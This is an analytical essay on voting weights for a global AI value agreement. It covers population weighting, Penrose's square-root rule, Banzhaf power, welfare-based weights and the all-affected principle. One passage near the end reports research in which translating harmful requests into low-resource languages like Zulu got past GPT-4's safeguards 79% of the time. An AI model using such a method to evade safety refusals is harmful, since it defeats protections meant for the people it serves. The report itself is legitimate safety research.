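India and China would together hold 35% of a population-weighted vote, enough to block any text that needed two thirds. On a simple majority, states with about 77% of the remaining population would have to vote together to defeat them. The 37 UN members with populations under a million have about 12 million people in total, so their combined vote would count for about as much as Haiti's.

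Even campaigners for global democracy find strict population weighting hard to accept. The Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able to dominate…* rejects strictly proportional seats for now, arguing that they would marginalise the overwhelming majority of countries.

The importance of India and China's combined 35% depends on whether they would vote together, and a standing alliance on AI seems unlikely. They fought a war in 1962, and soldiers from both countries died in a border clash in 2020. In December 2023, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, India voted against it and China abstained.

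On some questions, though, they wouldn't need one. Both governments stress access to AI for developing countries and each state's right to shape its own AI policy. If a draft proposed outside scrutiny of how governments use AI at home, both could easily vote no for their own reasons. Under a two-thirds rule, their votes would defeat it even if the other 191 states supported it.

The more general worry is that some groups would nearly always be outvoted. According to Oxford University Press' case study, this is likely in a global assembly because the world's regions have different problems and interests. If the same people lose every time, strangers largely determine their lives, and the assembly's legitimacy suffers. The case study also gives a reason for hope, which goes back to James Madison. In a larger political body, groups that are minorities in their own countries can find allies elsewhere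 and sometimes form a majority.

The hope for alliances across borders fits an assembly of elected representatives much better than a meeting of governments. If an Indian privacy campaigner and a Brazilian one elect their own representatives, those representatives can vote together. If their governments cast block votes, each campaigner only adds to the weight of their country's vote, whatever position it takes. Population weighting among governments therefore gives large states the share of votes they would have in a world parliament, without creating the cross-border alliances that might make that share tolerable.

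Whether a lasting minority would have reason to accept the results probably depends on the issue. A Tuvaluan could accept them as an individual, since her vote would count as much as anyone else's, and she might often be on the winning side if most people in the world agreed with her. This is plausible for values such as honesty or human oversight, where opinion probably doesn't follow borders very closely. It is much less plausible for support for small languages in AI systems, because nearly everyone who cares about that belongs to a small group. The group's members would each count equally, but that wouldn't give them much reason to expect fair treatment next time.

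Small peoples could keep losing under population weighting, but most of humanity could keep losing if every state has an equal vote. Large countries have other ways to make themselves heard, while Tuvalu has few. That is a reason to protect small peoples with guarantees or a separate count of states, but it doesn't justify giving each of their members thousands of times the say of an Indian.

### Do population weights reward growth?

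If voting weight follows population, a government gains votes as its country's population grows and loses them as it shrinks. According to Worldometer, the Democratic Republic of Congo is growing by 3.2% a year, fast enough to double in about 22 years, while China is losing more than three million people a year. One can object that a country shouldn't gain influence over AI values because its people have more children.

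Population weighting seems unlikely to give governments much incentive to increase their populations. India would have to add roughly 100 million people to gain one percentage point of the vote, and no sensible government would take on the cost of schools and hospitals for that. Once those people exist, they have the same claim to a say as anyone else, however many others live in their country.

The objection has influenced how India allocates seats in its own parliament. In 1976 parliament froze each state's number of seats in the lower house on the basis of the 1971 census, so that states wouldn't lose seats by bringing down their birth rates. It later extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. This protected the states with slower growth but made representation less equal, because the faster-growing states ended up with more people per seat.

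An international rule could also set the date of its population count. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA decisions without Charter amendment* (2017), a world federalist proposal, includes a test based on population at a stipulated date and would update that date from time to time. More frequent updates would keep the weights accurate but strengthen any incentive to inflate them. A government could still inflate its count without adding any people. India would have the largest weight, but its last completed census dates from 2011, so that weight would rest on an estimate. Governments would have a new reason to dispute the estimate if votes depended on it.

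AI could make the objection much stronger. If a government recognised AI systems as persons, it could multiply its population by copying them, at a fraction of the cost of raising children. A population rule would need a definition of a person that governments couldn't change on their own. An AI value agreement might also have to decide whether any AI system fits that definition, so states would need to agree on who is a person before they could weight votes on the question by population.

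### India's claim from population

India has the most to gain from population weighting, and its leaders mention its size. PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the government's account of Narendra Modi's speech in New Delhi on 19 February, reports that the prime minister welcomed the participants on behalf of 1.4 billion Indians and called India "a nation representing one-sixth of humanity". This slightly understates India's share of the world's people, which is almost 18%.

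Modi used the number to explain why India was a fitting host, and he didn't ask for more votes. The five-part vision for AI in his speech included national sovereignty, which he explained as a claim about who owns data. At the leaders' session, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he suggested embedding human values in AI and called for putting the priorities of the Global South at the centre of AI governance. He made that call on behalf of a much larger group than Indians, and most of the governments in that group would lose weight if votes followed population.

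The South Centre reports that 92 countries had signed the summit's main text, the New Delhi Declaration, by March 2026. The declaration stresses respect for national sovereignty, and like most diplomatic texts, its authority comes from the number of countries that signed it.

India does cite its population to claim more power, but in the form of a permanent seat on the Security Council. Speaking to the General Assembly in 2020, Modi said that India had more than 18% of the world's people and asked how long it would be kept out of the UN's decision-making structures. A permanent seat would require a Charter amendment, and so the support of many small states. Campaigning against their equal votes would make that support harder to win.

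## How voting weight turns into voting power

Population weighting would give India about 18% of the votes, but not necessarily 18% of the voting power. A state's voting weight is the number or share of votes it may cast, and its voting power is the chance that its vote decides the result. For example, a shareholder with 51% of a company's stock has all the power when a simple majority decides (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2006, *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*).

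Small members can also have more power than their share of the votes. Suppose three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. No state can pass a proposal alone, but any two can pass it together, so all three have equal power. If the threshold rises to 52, the smallest state has no power, because its votes and those of one larger state add up to only 51.

### The Banzhaf measure

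The American lawyer John Banzhaf published the standard measure of voting power in 1965. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, had worked out an equivalent one in 1946, but few people had noticed.

Any group of the other states, including the empty group, could vote yes on a proposal. A state is decisive for a group if the proposal fails with only that group's votes and passes when the state's votes are added. The state's Banzhaf power is the share of groups for which it is decisive. With *n* states, there are 2^(*n*−1) groups to check.

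In the example, call the large states A and B and the small one C. At a threshold of 51, there are four groups to check for C:

- If neither A nor B votes yes, C's 2 votes aren't enough.
- If only A votes yes, C raises the total from 49 to 51 and decides the result.
- If only B votes yes, C decides the result in the same way.
- If both vote yes, the proposal already has 98 votes and passes without C.

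C is decisive for two of the four groups, so its power is 1/2. A is also decisive for two, the group with only B and the group with only C, and B is likewise decisive for two. At a threshold of 52, A and B still have a power of 1/2 each, but C's power falls to zero.

Counting every group once means assuming that each state votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Real assemblies don't vote this way. When the General Assembly adopted its text on the Commonwealth of Independent States by 114 votes to 1, no single state was close to decisive. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, grants that the measure may help little in predicting a particular vote. The measure is meant for comparing rules before anyone knows which issues will come up or who will side with whom.

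If all 193 members of the General Assembly vote and a simple majority decides, a state is decisive when the other 192 split 96 to 96. If each state votes by flipping a fair coin, this happens in about 5.7% of votes, whether the state is India or Tuvalu.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose had the General Assembly in mind in 1946. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he hoped the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government, and he wanted to know how many votes each country should have in it. His aim was to give every citizen of the world the same indirect power over its decisions. The argument has five steps:

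1. A citizen decides the Assembly's result only if her vote decides her country's position and her country's vote decides the result. If the two events are independent, her indirect power is the product of their probabilities.
2. Suppose her country has *N* citizens, where *N* is odd, and each votes yes or no independently at even odds. Her vote decides the country's position when the other *N*−1 citizens split exactly in half.
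3. The chance of this is the number of ways to pick half of *N*−1 people, divided by 2^(*N*−1). It is 1/2 with three citizens and 3/8 with five. For large *N*, Stirling's approximation for factorials gives about √(2/(π*N*)).
4. So a citizen of a country with four times the population has half the chance of deciding its position, rather than a quarter.
5. To make up for this, a country's voting power in the Assembly must grow with the square root of its population.

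The square root appears because independent votes largely cancel out. The typical gap between yes and no votes grows only with √*N*, so the chance of an exact tie falls much more slowly than the population grows.

If everyone voted, a Tuvaluan would have about a 1 in 121 chance of deciding Tuvalu's position, and an Indian about a 1 in 48,000 chance of deciding India's. India has about 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, so Penrose's rule would give India about 397 times Tuvalu's voting power. India's population is about 2,700 times that of Malta (roughly 550,000), so India would have about 52 times Malta's voting power.

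On these assumptions, one state, one vote gives a Tuvaluan about 400 times the indirect power of an Indian, which is far less than the 158,000-fold gap in votes per person. If power followed weight, population weighting would instead give an Indian about 400 times the indirect power of a Tuvaluan. India's delegation would have 158,000 times the power of Tuvalu's, but each Indian's chance of deciding India's position is about 400 times smaller than a Tuvaluan's chance of deciding Tuvalu's.

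### A threshold that matches power to weight

Penrose's rule is about power, but an assembly can only assign weights. Słomczyński and Życzkowski looked for a threshold at which each state's share of the power would match its share of the weight. They gave each of the European Union's then 25 member states a weight proportional to the square root of its population, and calculated every state's Banzhaf power at different thresholds. The shares were almost the same at a threshold of about 62% of the total weight. For 27 members, the best threshold was 61.4%. Germany would have had 9.55% of the weight and 9.54% of the power, and Malta 0.66% of each.

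They found such a threshold in randomly generated unions too, and it fell as the number of members rose, from an average of 66% with 10 members to 61.4% with 26. The case for it is "empirical and numerical rather than rigorous", as *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) notes. A common approximation to the best threshold is

½ × (1 + √(total population) / sum of the square roots of the members' populations).

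For the UN's 193 members, this gives about 55%. India would have about 4.6% of the weight, compared with 0.5% under equal votes and 18% under population weighting.

A simple majority is fairly close to 55%, but two thirds isn't. Raising the threshold makes power more equal than weight, and under unanimity every state has the same power. Simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) support the idea that Banzhaf power follows weight in large assemblies when the threshold is 50%, but not at other thresholds. If states adopted square-root weights for an AI value agreement but required a two-thirds majority, the higher threshold would undo part of the weights' intended effect.

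The rule has had some political support, though not always for Penrose's reasons. Poland's government campaigned for it during the EU's treaty negotiations in 2007. By Słomczyński and Życzkowski's figures, the rule would have given Poland 6.5% of the voting power instead of 5.9% under the EU's draft constitution, and cut Germany's from 11.9% to 9.5%.

### Voters are not coin flips

The coin-flip assumption predicts unrealistically close votes in large countries. If 1.48 billion Indians voted independently at even odds, the yes share would fall between 49.997% and 50.003% in about 19 referendums out of 20.

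Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption against election results. If it were right, the winner's percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, which is a power of −0.5. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power across states was −0.16. They found similarly weak relationships in elections to the US Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Overall, they put the power at around −0.1.

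Gelman and colleagues' explanation is that voters don't make up their minds independently. Recessions, scandals and popular candidates move opinion across whole regions and countries. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its results would vary about six times less if it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, but they don't. To test this explanation, they took presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swing and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. The best-fitting power was then −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-flip model predicts.

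If percentage margins hardly depend on a country's population *N*, a citizen's chance of deciding the national result is roughly proportional to 1/*N* rather than 1/√*N*. Gelman and colleagues concluded that weights proportional to population are basically fair. Taken literally, their data imply weights proportional to the 0.9th power of population, which would give India about 48,000 times Tuvalu's weight. The researchers hesitated to recommend such an awkward rule.

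Supporters of the square-root rule reply that the coin flips aren't meant to predict how people will vote. The economist Dennis Leech argued that each voter has a right to choose either way, so a constitution should count every combination of votes equally. Gelman and colleagues answered that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations as equally likely, for example by making voters from the same country more likely to agree.

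Gelman and colleagues seem right about this. Penrose's rule is meant to equalise people's chances of affecting a decision, and it fails to do that if the estimate of those chances is badly wrong. But their data come from elections between parties and candidates. There is no similar record of national votes on how AI should behave, so the size of the correction for agreements on AI values is uncertain.

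### Weights that maximise welfare

In *On the Weights of Nations*, the economists Barberà and Jackson (2006) asked which voting weights would make people best off in total, rather than which would give them equal power. In their model, a country's weight should equal the net support its vote is expected to reveal. If a government votes yes and 62% of its people agree while 38% don't, the net support is 24% of the population. Adding these figures across countries gives the best available estimate of whether a proposal does more good than harm.

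A small example shows why this needn't lead to proportional weights. Two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, and gains 1 if the outcome is the one she wants and loses 1 if it isn't. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the third country decides every vote, and the expected total gain is 1.5. But the third country's citizens will often split 2 to 1, so its majority outnumbers its minority by only 1.5 people on average. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two countries can outvote the other, just as they could with one vote each, and the expected total gain rises to 1.75.

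How weights should grow with population therefore depends on how opinion divides inside countries. Barberà and Jackson compared two simple cases, in both of which each country consists of blocks of people who think alike:

- If blocks have the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and their disagreements largely cancel out. For countries with many blocks, the best weights follow the square root of population.
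- If every country has the same number of blocks, a larger country has larger ones. The best weights are then proportional to population.

If people held their views independently, India's vote would represent an average net support of about 31,000 people, out of 1.48 billion, and Tuvalu's would represent about 77. If both countries split 60 to 40, net support would be 295 million people in India and 1,872 in Tuvalu.

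Barberà and Jackson thought Europe fell somewhere in between, because small countries contain more than one block but surely fewer than large countries do.

Their method has a drawback for anyone who starts from the equality of persons, because it maximises the total benefit however unequally people share it. If every country has the same number of blocks, citizens of larger countries can expect to do better, because their governments have more voting weight and agree with them at least as often. But both approaches lead to the same two candidates, square-root and proportional weights, for a similar reason.

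### Decisions with more than two options

Many decisions about AI values are matters of degree, such as how much human oversight a medical AI system needs. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017) studied choices of this kind, with options along a line. In their model, each government takes the position of its median citizen, who has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The assembly then adopts the weighted median of the governments' positions, which has half the total voting weight on either side.

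In a country of *N* people, each citizen has a 1/*N* chance of being the median voter, so equal influence requires each government's chance of being the assembly's median to be proportional to its country's population. If people hold independent views, large countries already have an advantage, because the median of a larger group varies less and lies near the centre of opinion more often. This advantage is proportional to √*N*, so voting weights that are also proportional to √*N* make a government's chance of being the assembly's median proportional to √*N* × √*N* = *N*.

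The advantage disappears quickly if people in the same country share some of their views. In an earlier version of the work, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, gave a formula for the variance of a country's median position:

πσ²/(2*N*) + τ²

Here σ is the spread of individual views within a country, and τ is the spread of the views that compatriots share. If τ is only 5% of σ, India's median is about 3% more likely than Tuvalu's to lie at the centre, whereas with independent views it would be nearly 400 times as likely. Even this small shared component means that equal influence requires weights roughly proportional to population, so the published article calls the square-root result "fragile".

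Kurz, Maaser and Napel also argue in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) that if citizens were interchangeable, nobody should object to redrawing borders until every constituency had the same population. The question of weights would then go away. Tuvaluans would object to such a change because they share a language, a history and a government, which also makes them likely to share some views.

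When people within a country share views, Kurz and colleagues recommend making each country's score on the Shapley–Shubik index proportional to its population. This index, an alternative to Banzhaf's measure, is the chance that a state takes the total past the threshold when states join the yes side one at a time in random order. In a large assembly without dominant members, following the recommendation is nearly the same as weighting votes by population.

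The UN might not be such an assembly, because India and China would together have 35% of the weight. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, cites Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in bodies with a few large members and many tiny ones. Population weights might therefore give the largest states somewhat more influence than they should have under the theory.

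### Which facts about opinion on AI would matter

These results make part of the dispute over voting weights empirical. The table shows what would have to be true of public opinion for each set of weights to serve citizens equally well.

| Weights | What opinion would have to be like | India's weight relative to Tuvalu's | India's weight relative to Malta's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The majority leads by the same number of people in every country | 1 | 1 |
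| Square root | People, or small groups of the same size, form their views independently | 397 | 52 |
| 0.9th power | Percentage margins shrink slightly as countries grow | 48,000 | 1,200 |
| Proportional | Percentage margins are about the same in large and small countries | 158,000 | 2,700 |

The condition for equal weights can't realistically be met. If Tuvaluans split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the majority leads by 1,872 people, and the majority in India would have to lead by the same number. Even if every Indian decided by flipping a coin, the gap would usually be larger. Equal votes therefore need some other justification, such as the equality of states.

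The choice between the other rules depends on whether people share views with their compatriots that they don't share with foreigners. A worldwide shift in opinion, for instance after an AI accident, wouldn't strengthen the case for proportional weights, because it would move every country in the same direction.

There is decent evidence that some opinion about AI divides by country. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online samples in China lean towards educated city dwellers, and optimism about products isn't a view about values. Still, the gap is so large that the square-root rule looks like a poor fit for questions closely tied to this optimism, such as how cautious developers should be.

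Other questions may divide people by occupation, religion or age in much the same way everywhere. Translators in Brazil and Vietnam may agree more with each other about AI than with their own governments. Large countries probably contain more of these groups than small ones, which would favour weights that grow somewhat more slowly than population. Many basic values, such as not using AI to defraud people, probably have majority support in nearly every country, in which case all the rules give the same result.

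Kurz, Maaser and Napel suggested in 2012 that an assembly could use different weights for different policy areas. The idea makes sense in theory but would be hard to apply to an AI value agreement, which usually covers oversight, privacy, fairness and development in one text. States would also argue over which policy area a proposal belonged to, since that could decide whether it passed.

The models also assume that countries' opinions are independent. EU members often coordinate their positions, as do members of the Group of 77, so a state's influence may depend more on its place in a coalition than on its own weight. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that without this independence, the best rule would no longer be a simple set of weights.

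### Governments that hold no free vote

Penrose's calculation assumes that each country holds a free referendum before its government votes. No country does this for UN texts on AI. Citizens of democracies have some indirect influence because they elect their governments, although AI is one election issue among many. Under a government that ignores public opinion, a citizen has no chance of deciding her country's position, so giving the country more voting weight gives her no voting power.

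The same problem affects weights based on welfare. Barberà and Jackson note that a large country whose dictator votes without regard to the population's preferences should have less weight than a smaller country with a responsive government. If the dictator's vote is unrelated to what people want, its weight should be zero. By V-Dem's count of autocracies, this could apply to most of the weight in a population-weighted vote.

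But autocracies don't always ignore public opinion. A government might follow its people's wishes on AI fraud, where it has little reason not to, and vote against their wishes on AI surveillance of its critics. Taken literally, the welfare formula would then give the government a positive weight on fraud and a negative one on surveillance. No assembly would agree to that, and a census couldn't supply the weights anyway, because someone would have to judge, issue by issue, how well each government represents its people.

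## Affectedness as a ground for having a say

Population weights and square-root weights both give everyone the same influence, regardless of how much a decision about AI would affect them. Many people think influence should depend on how much a decision affects someone. Guterres relied on this idea in Bridgetown, and Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

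### Being affected, being subjected and having a stake

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known defence in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Democracies usually group voters by territory, which Goodin thought was justified mainly because neighbours tend to affect each other's interests. His *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that distance is no longer a good reason to exclude anyone, because people now have frequent and important dealings with others far away as well as nearby.

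The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a rule binds or coerces. Claudio López-Guerra used it in 2005 to argue that permanent expatriates should lose their vote, because they no longer live under the laws they would be voting on. Arash Abizadeh used it in 2008 to argue for a much larger electorate, reasoning that foreigners should have a say in a state's border regime because it coerces them as well as citizens.

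One of Goodin's examples is a fishing quota that binds only a country's own crews but also affects foreign crews who fish the same stock. The foreign crews have a claim to a say if being affected is enough, but not if a person must be bound by the quota.

Neither principle specifies how much say each person should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed that people's power in a decision should be proportional to their stakes. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. Someone with no stake gets no power, and one person, one vote is the special case in which everyone has an equal stake.

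They argued that equal power can be disrespectful when it lets people who hardly care about an outcome overrule those whose lives depend on it. They also argued that people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power where they have the most at stake. Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a proposal would let people ask a human to review automated decisions about their benefits. One claimant would gain 10 units of well-being from it, and two taxpayers would lose 3 each. The proposal would do more good than harm, but it fails by 2 to 1 with equal votes and passes by 10 to 6 only if votes are proportional to stakes.

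In general, person *i*'s weight in a choice between options *x* and *y* is

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

Here *I*ᵢ is how well *i*'s interests fare under an option, and *f* is a function that can give more weight to gains for badly off people. If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the larger total of *f*(*I*ᵢ) always wins.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that already knew everyone's stakes would still need to vote, because stakes measure the size of an interest but not its direction. A government may know that rules on AI in hiring matter a great deal to job applicants without knowing which rules they want.

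Weighting votes by stakes could help small groups that keep losing. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted by stakes. Speakers of a small language are in roughly the same position as the outvoted supporter when a proposal would require AI companies to support their language.

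But the small stakes of a very large number of people add up. If all 9,362 Tuvaluans wanted such a rule for their language and everyone else in the world opposed it, the average Tuvaluan's stake would have to be about 880,000 times the average outsider's for Tuvalu to win.

### A text that binds almost nobody

These principles lead to very different conclusions about a non-binding text on AI values. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation could affect billions of people if governments write it into law or companies design their products around it, but no ordinary person has to obey it.

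If being subjected means having a legal duty to comply, the only subjects are UNESCO's member states, through their reporting duties. Each state has the same duties, so the all-subjected principle would seem to support one state, one vote, though only on the basis of those reporting duties. If being subjected means being coerced, nobody has a claim to a say, and a committee of experts could write the world's AI values without wronging anyone.

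Supporters of the all-subjected principle can reply that coercion may come later, as it would under Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call. However, in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, Koenig-Archibugi (2016) points out that whether anyone uses coercion depends on who makes the decision. The principle therefore has to cover everyone whom the decision-makers could coerce, and he thinks it can be very hard to separate a capacity to coerce people from a capacity to affect their interests. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) similarly suggest that the all-subjected principle works best as a part of the all-affected principle.

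It seems right to count influence when deciding who is affected by an agreement on AI values. Such agreements work mostly by influencing later laws and products, so a principle that ignored influence would miss most of their effects. It would miss fewer if states turned the agreement into a treaty and passed laws to carry it out.

### Who should have a say, according to Erman and Furendal

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, have applied democratic theory to AI governance since 2022. They began by observing that non-binding ethics guidelines regulate much of AI, and by assuming that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair (Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

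In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (*Political Studies*, 2024), Erman and Furendal criticise the view that AI governance is good as long as it produces good effects. They assume that legitimacy also requires a "democratic minimum" in how people make the rules, and conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. They also distinguish governance *of* AI from governance *by* AI, and argue that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would make governance less legitimate.

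The later works are more direct about who should have a say. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) reason that AI affects everyone, so its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. They add that the details depend on why we value democracy. Someone who values it because it protects people's interests will want to include everyone affected, while someone who values it because it justifies coercion may be content to include only those subjected to it.

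Erman and Furendal warn in a 2026 handbook chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, that control by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies. They call for robust legal frameworks and inclusive structures through which people affected by AI can influence its regulation. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that technology companies may improve accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratise AI governance.

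Affectedness is a strong reason to include everyone, but it doesn't determine any state's voting weight. If AI affects everyone, affectedness can distinguish an Indian from a Tuvaluan only by degree, and a voting rule would need some way to measure that degree.

### Counting users

The simplest measure of affectedness is how many people in a country use AI. Suppose three countries have populations of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion, and 60%, 10% and 5% of their people, respectively, use it.

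| Population | People using AI | Share with equal votes | Share by population | Share by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 million | 33.3% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 33.3% | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 million | 50 million | 33.3% | 90.1% | 75.8% |

Counting users instead of population multiplies the smallest country's share of the votes by ten, but that country wouldn't gain any voting power under the usual simple-majority or two-thirds rules, because the largest country could pass a text alone. If a text needed 80% of the votes, the largest country could still pass it alone with population weights, but with user weights it would need one of the others.

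A country's share of users equals its share of population multiplied by its adoption rate and divided by the average adoption rate, which is 5.9% in this example. User weights are therefore population weights corrected for differences in adoption, and the correction disappears as adoption rates converge. If 60% of people in all three countries used AI, the last two columns would be identical.

The correction is also small compared with the population differences between countries. Even if every Tuvaluan used AI and India's adoption rate stayed at roughly its late-2025 level, India would have about 17,000 times as many users. Small states that hope affectedness will protect their influence need a measure of it other than the number of users.

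### Where the users are

People often say that most AI users live in a few countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, has the broadest comparable data on this. The company measures use on its own devices and adjusts for differences in device ownership and internet access. It estimates that 16.3% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The table combines Microsoft's rates with UN population figures, so the user counts are approximate.

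| Country | Working-age people using AI | Users | Share of world's users | Share of world's people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16% | 160 million | 18% | 17% |
| India | 16% | 160 million | 18% | 18% |
| United States | 28% | 63 million | 7% | 4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 64% | 6 million | 0.7% | 0.1% |

China, India and the United States have about 44% of AI users and 39% of the world's people. On these figures, AI users are only slightly more concentrated than people are, and the claim is true mainly because a few countries have very large populations.

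Countries rank differently by AI users per head. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore came first, both above 60%, and the United States was 24th. Microsoft put adoption at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. Compared with population weighting, weighting by users would therefore help small, rich countries most proportionally, while India and China would keep nearly the same shares.

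The amount of AI use is more concentrated by country than the number of users. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of its model Claude and India for 7.2%. Per working-age person, Americans used Claude about 13 times as much as Indians. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so these figures don't measure Chinese use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, its second-largest market. That was about a ninth of ChatGPT's users worldwide, well below India's share of the world's population.

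Some of these gaps may close. OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors found that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Independent surveys disagree with the company data, sometimes by a wide margin. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in China in December 2025, nearly four times the number implied by Microsoft's rate. Replacing Microsoft's figure with this one would raise China's share of the world's users from 18% to about 46%. Part of the gap probably comes from a broader definition of use, so the same method might find more users in other countries too. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 72% of employees in emerging economies reported regularly using AI at work, compared with 49% in advanced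 ones. That reverses Microsoft's ranking, probably because online surveys of employees miss most of the people in poor countries who don't use AI.

The evidence on AI use is good enough to describe the broad pattern but far too weak to allocate votes. A government could gain much more voting weight by defining "user" broadly than by persuading its citizens to use AI, and much of the data that is comparable across countries belongs to companies that an agreement on AI values would try to influence.

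### People affected without using AI

Even perfect user data would leave out many people affected by AI, because it would count the officials who run a system but not the families subject to its decisions. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes automated systems that harmed people who had never chosen to use them. Australia's government had to cancel 400,000 welfare debts that its "Robodebt" scheme had wrongly issued. In the Netherlands, an algorithm's mistaken demands for repayment of child benefits pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

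Data workers help make AI whether or not they use it. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Few decisions about AI could matter more to those workers than one on how companies treat them, but they might have no say in it if only users were counted.

People who lose their jobs to AI often live in a different country from the people who use it. For example, an American bank might replace its call centre in Manila with an AI system whose users are in the United States. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations exposed to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. By that measure rich countries are more affected, although losing a job is worse for a worker without unemployment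 insurance.

Low use of AI among speakers of small languages can be a sign of harm. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* lists reliance on English-language data among the barriers for countries outside the small group that leads AI development. AI can also be less safe in these languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several languages for each request, they got past the safeguards of GPT-4, an older model, 79% of the time. In English they almost never succeeded. If votes were allocated by use, people whom AI serves badly would have less say in how to improve it.

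Future users pose a further problem, because an agreement made now may shape the AI systems that people use in twenty years. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now, and concludes that their absence from a decision doesn't violate the all-affected principle. Agreements on AI values mostly avoid this puzzle, because many of the people who will start using AI in the next twenty years are already alive. A large number of them are children in countries where few people use it today. Counting expected users would bring the weights closer to population shares, since adoption will probably become more even.

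### Who decides what is at stake

Defenders of affectedness could try to measure people's stakes directly instead of counting users. They would first have to decide which interests count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this requires a theory of justice, and they favour one that gives priority to the worst off, which would give poor people more voting weight.

Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle the disagreement democratically. Weighting votes by one theory settles it before anyone has voted. (They also object that a barely affected person could have a larger stake than someone whose life depends on the result, simply by being worse off. Under the formula that could happen only if the priority for the worst off were extreme.)

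The objection about disagreement is especially serious for AI values because the agreement is partly meant to decide which interests matter. People under AI surveillance have some of the largest stakes if privacy is a basic interest, but people without access to AI do if economic development is more important. A government that got its way on how to measure stakes would therefore also have settled much of the agreement's content in its favor.

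Asking states to report their own stakes wouldn't work either because, as Goodin notes, people who get extra votes for having more at stake have a reason to exaggerate. In 2014 he and Ana Tanasoca suggested giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Voters would have less reason to exaggerate, since they would have to give up influence over one issue to gain it over another. States could likewise divide a fixed number of votes among several UN texts, but someone would still have to set each state's total. Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal gives each person an equal amount, which for states would mean totals in proportion to population.

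Another objection is that weighting votes by present use rewards wealth. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. Angell and Huseby answer a similar objection by arguing that having more money at stake doesn't mean having a stronger interest. A poor community that might lose a place essential to its way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. This is a good defence of giving people a say in proportion to their stakes, but not of weighting votes by number of users, which would give someone who uses AI to polish emails more weight than a non-user whose welfare benefits depend on it.

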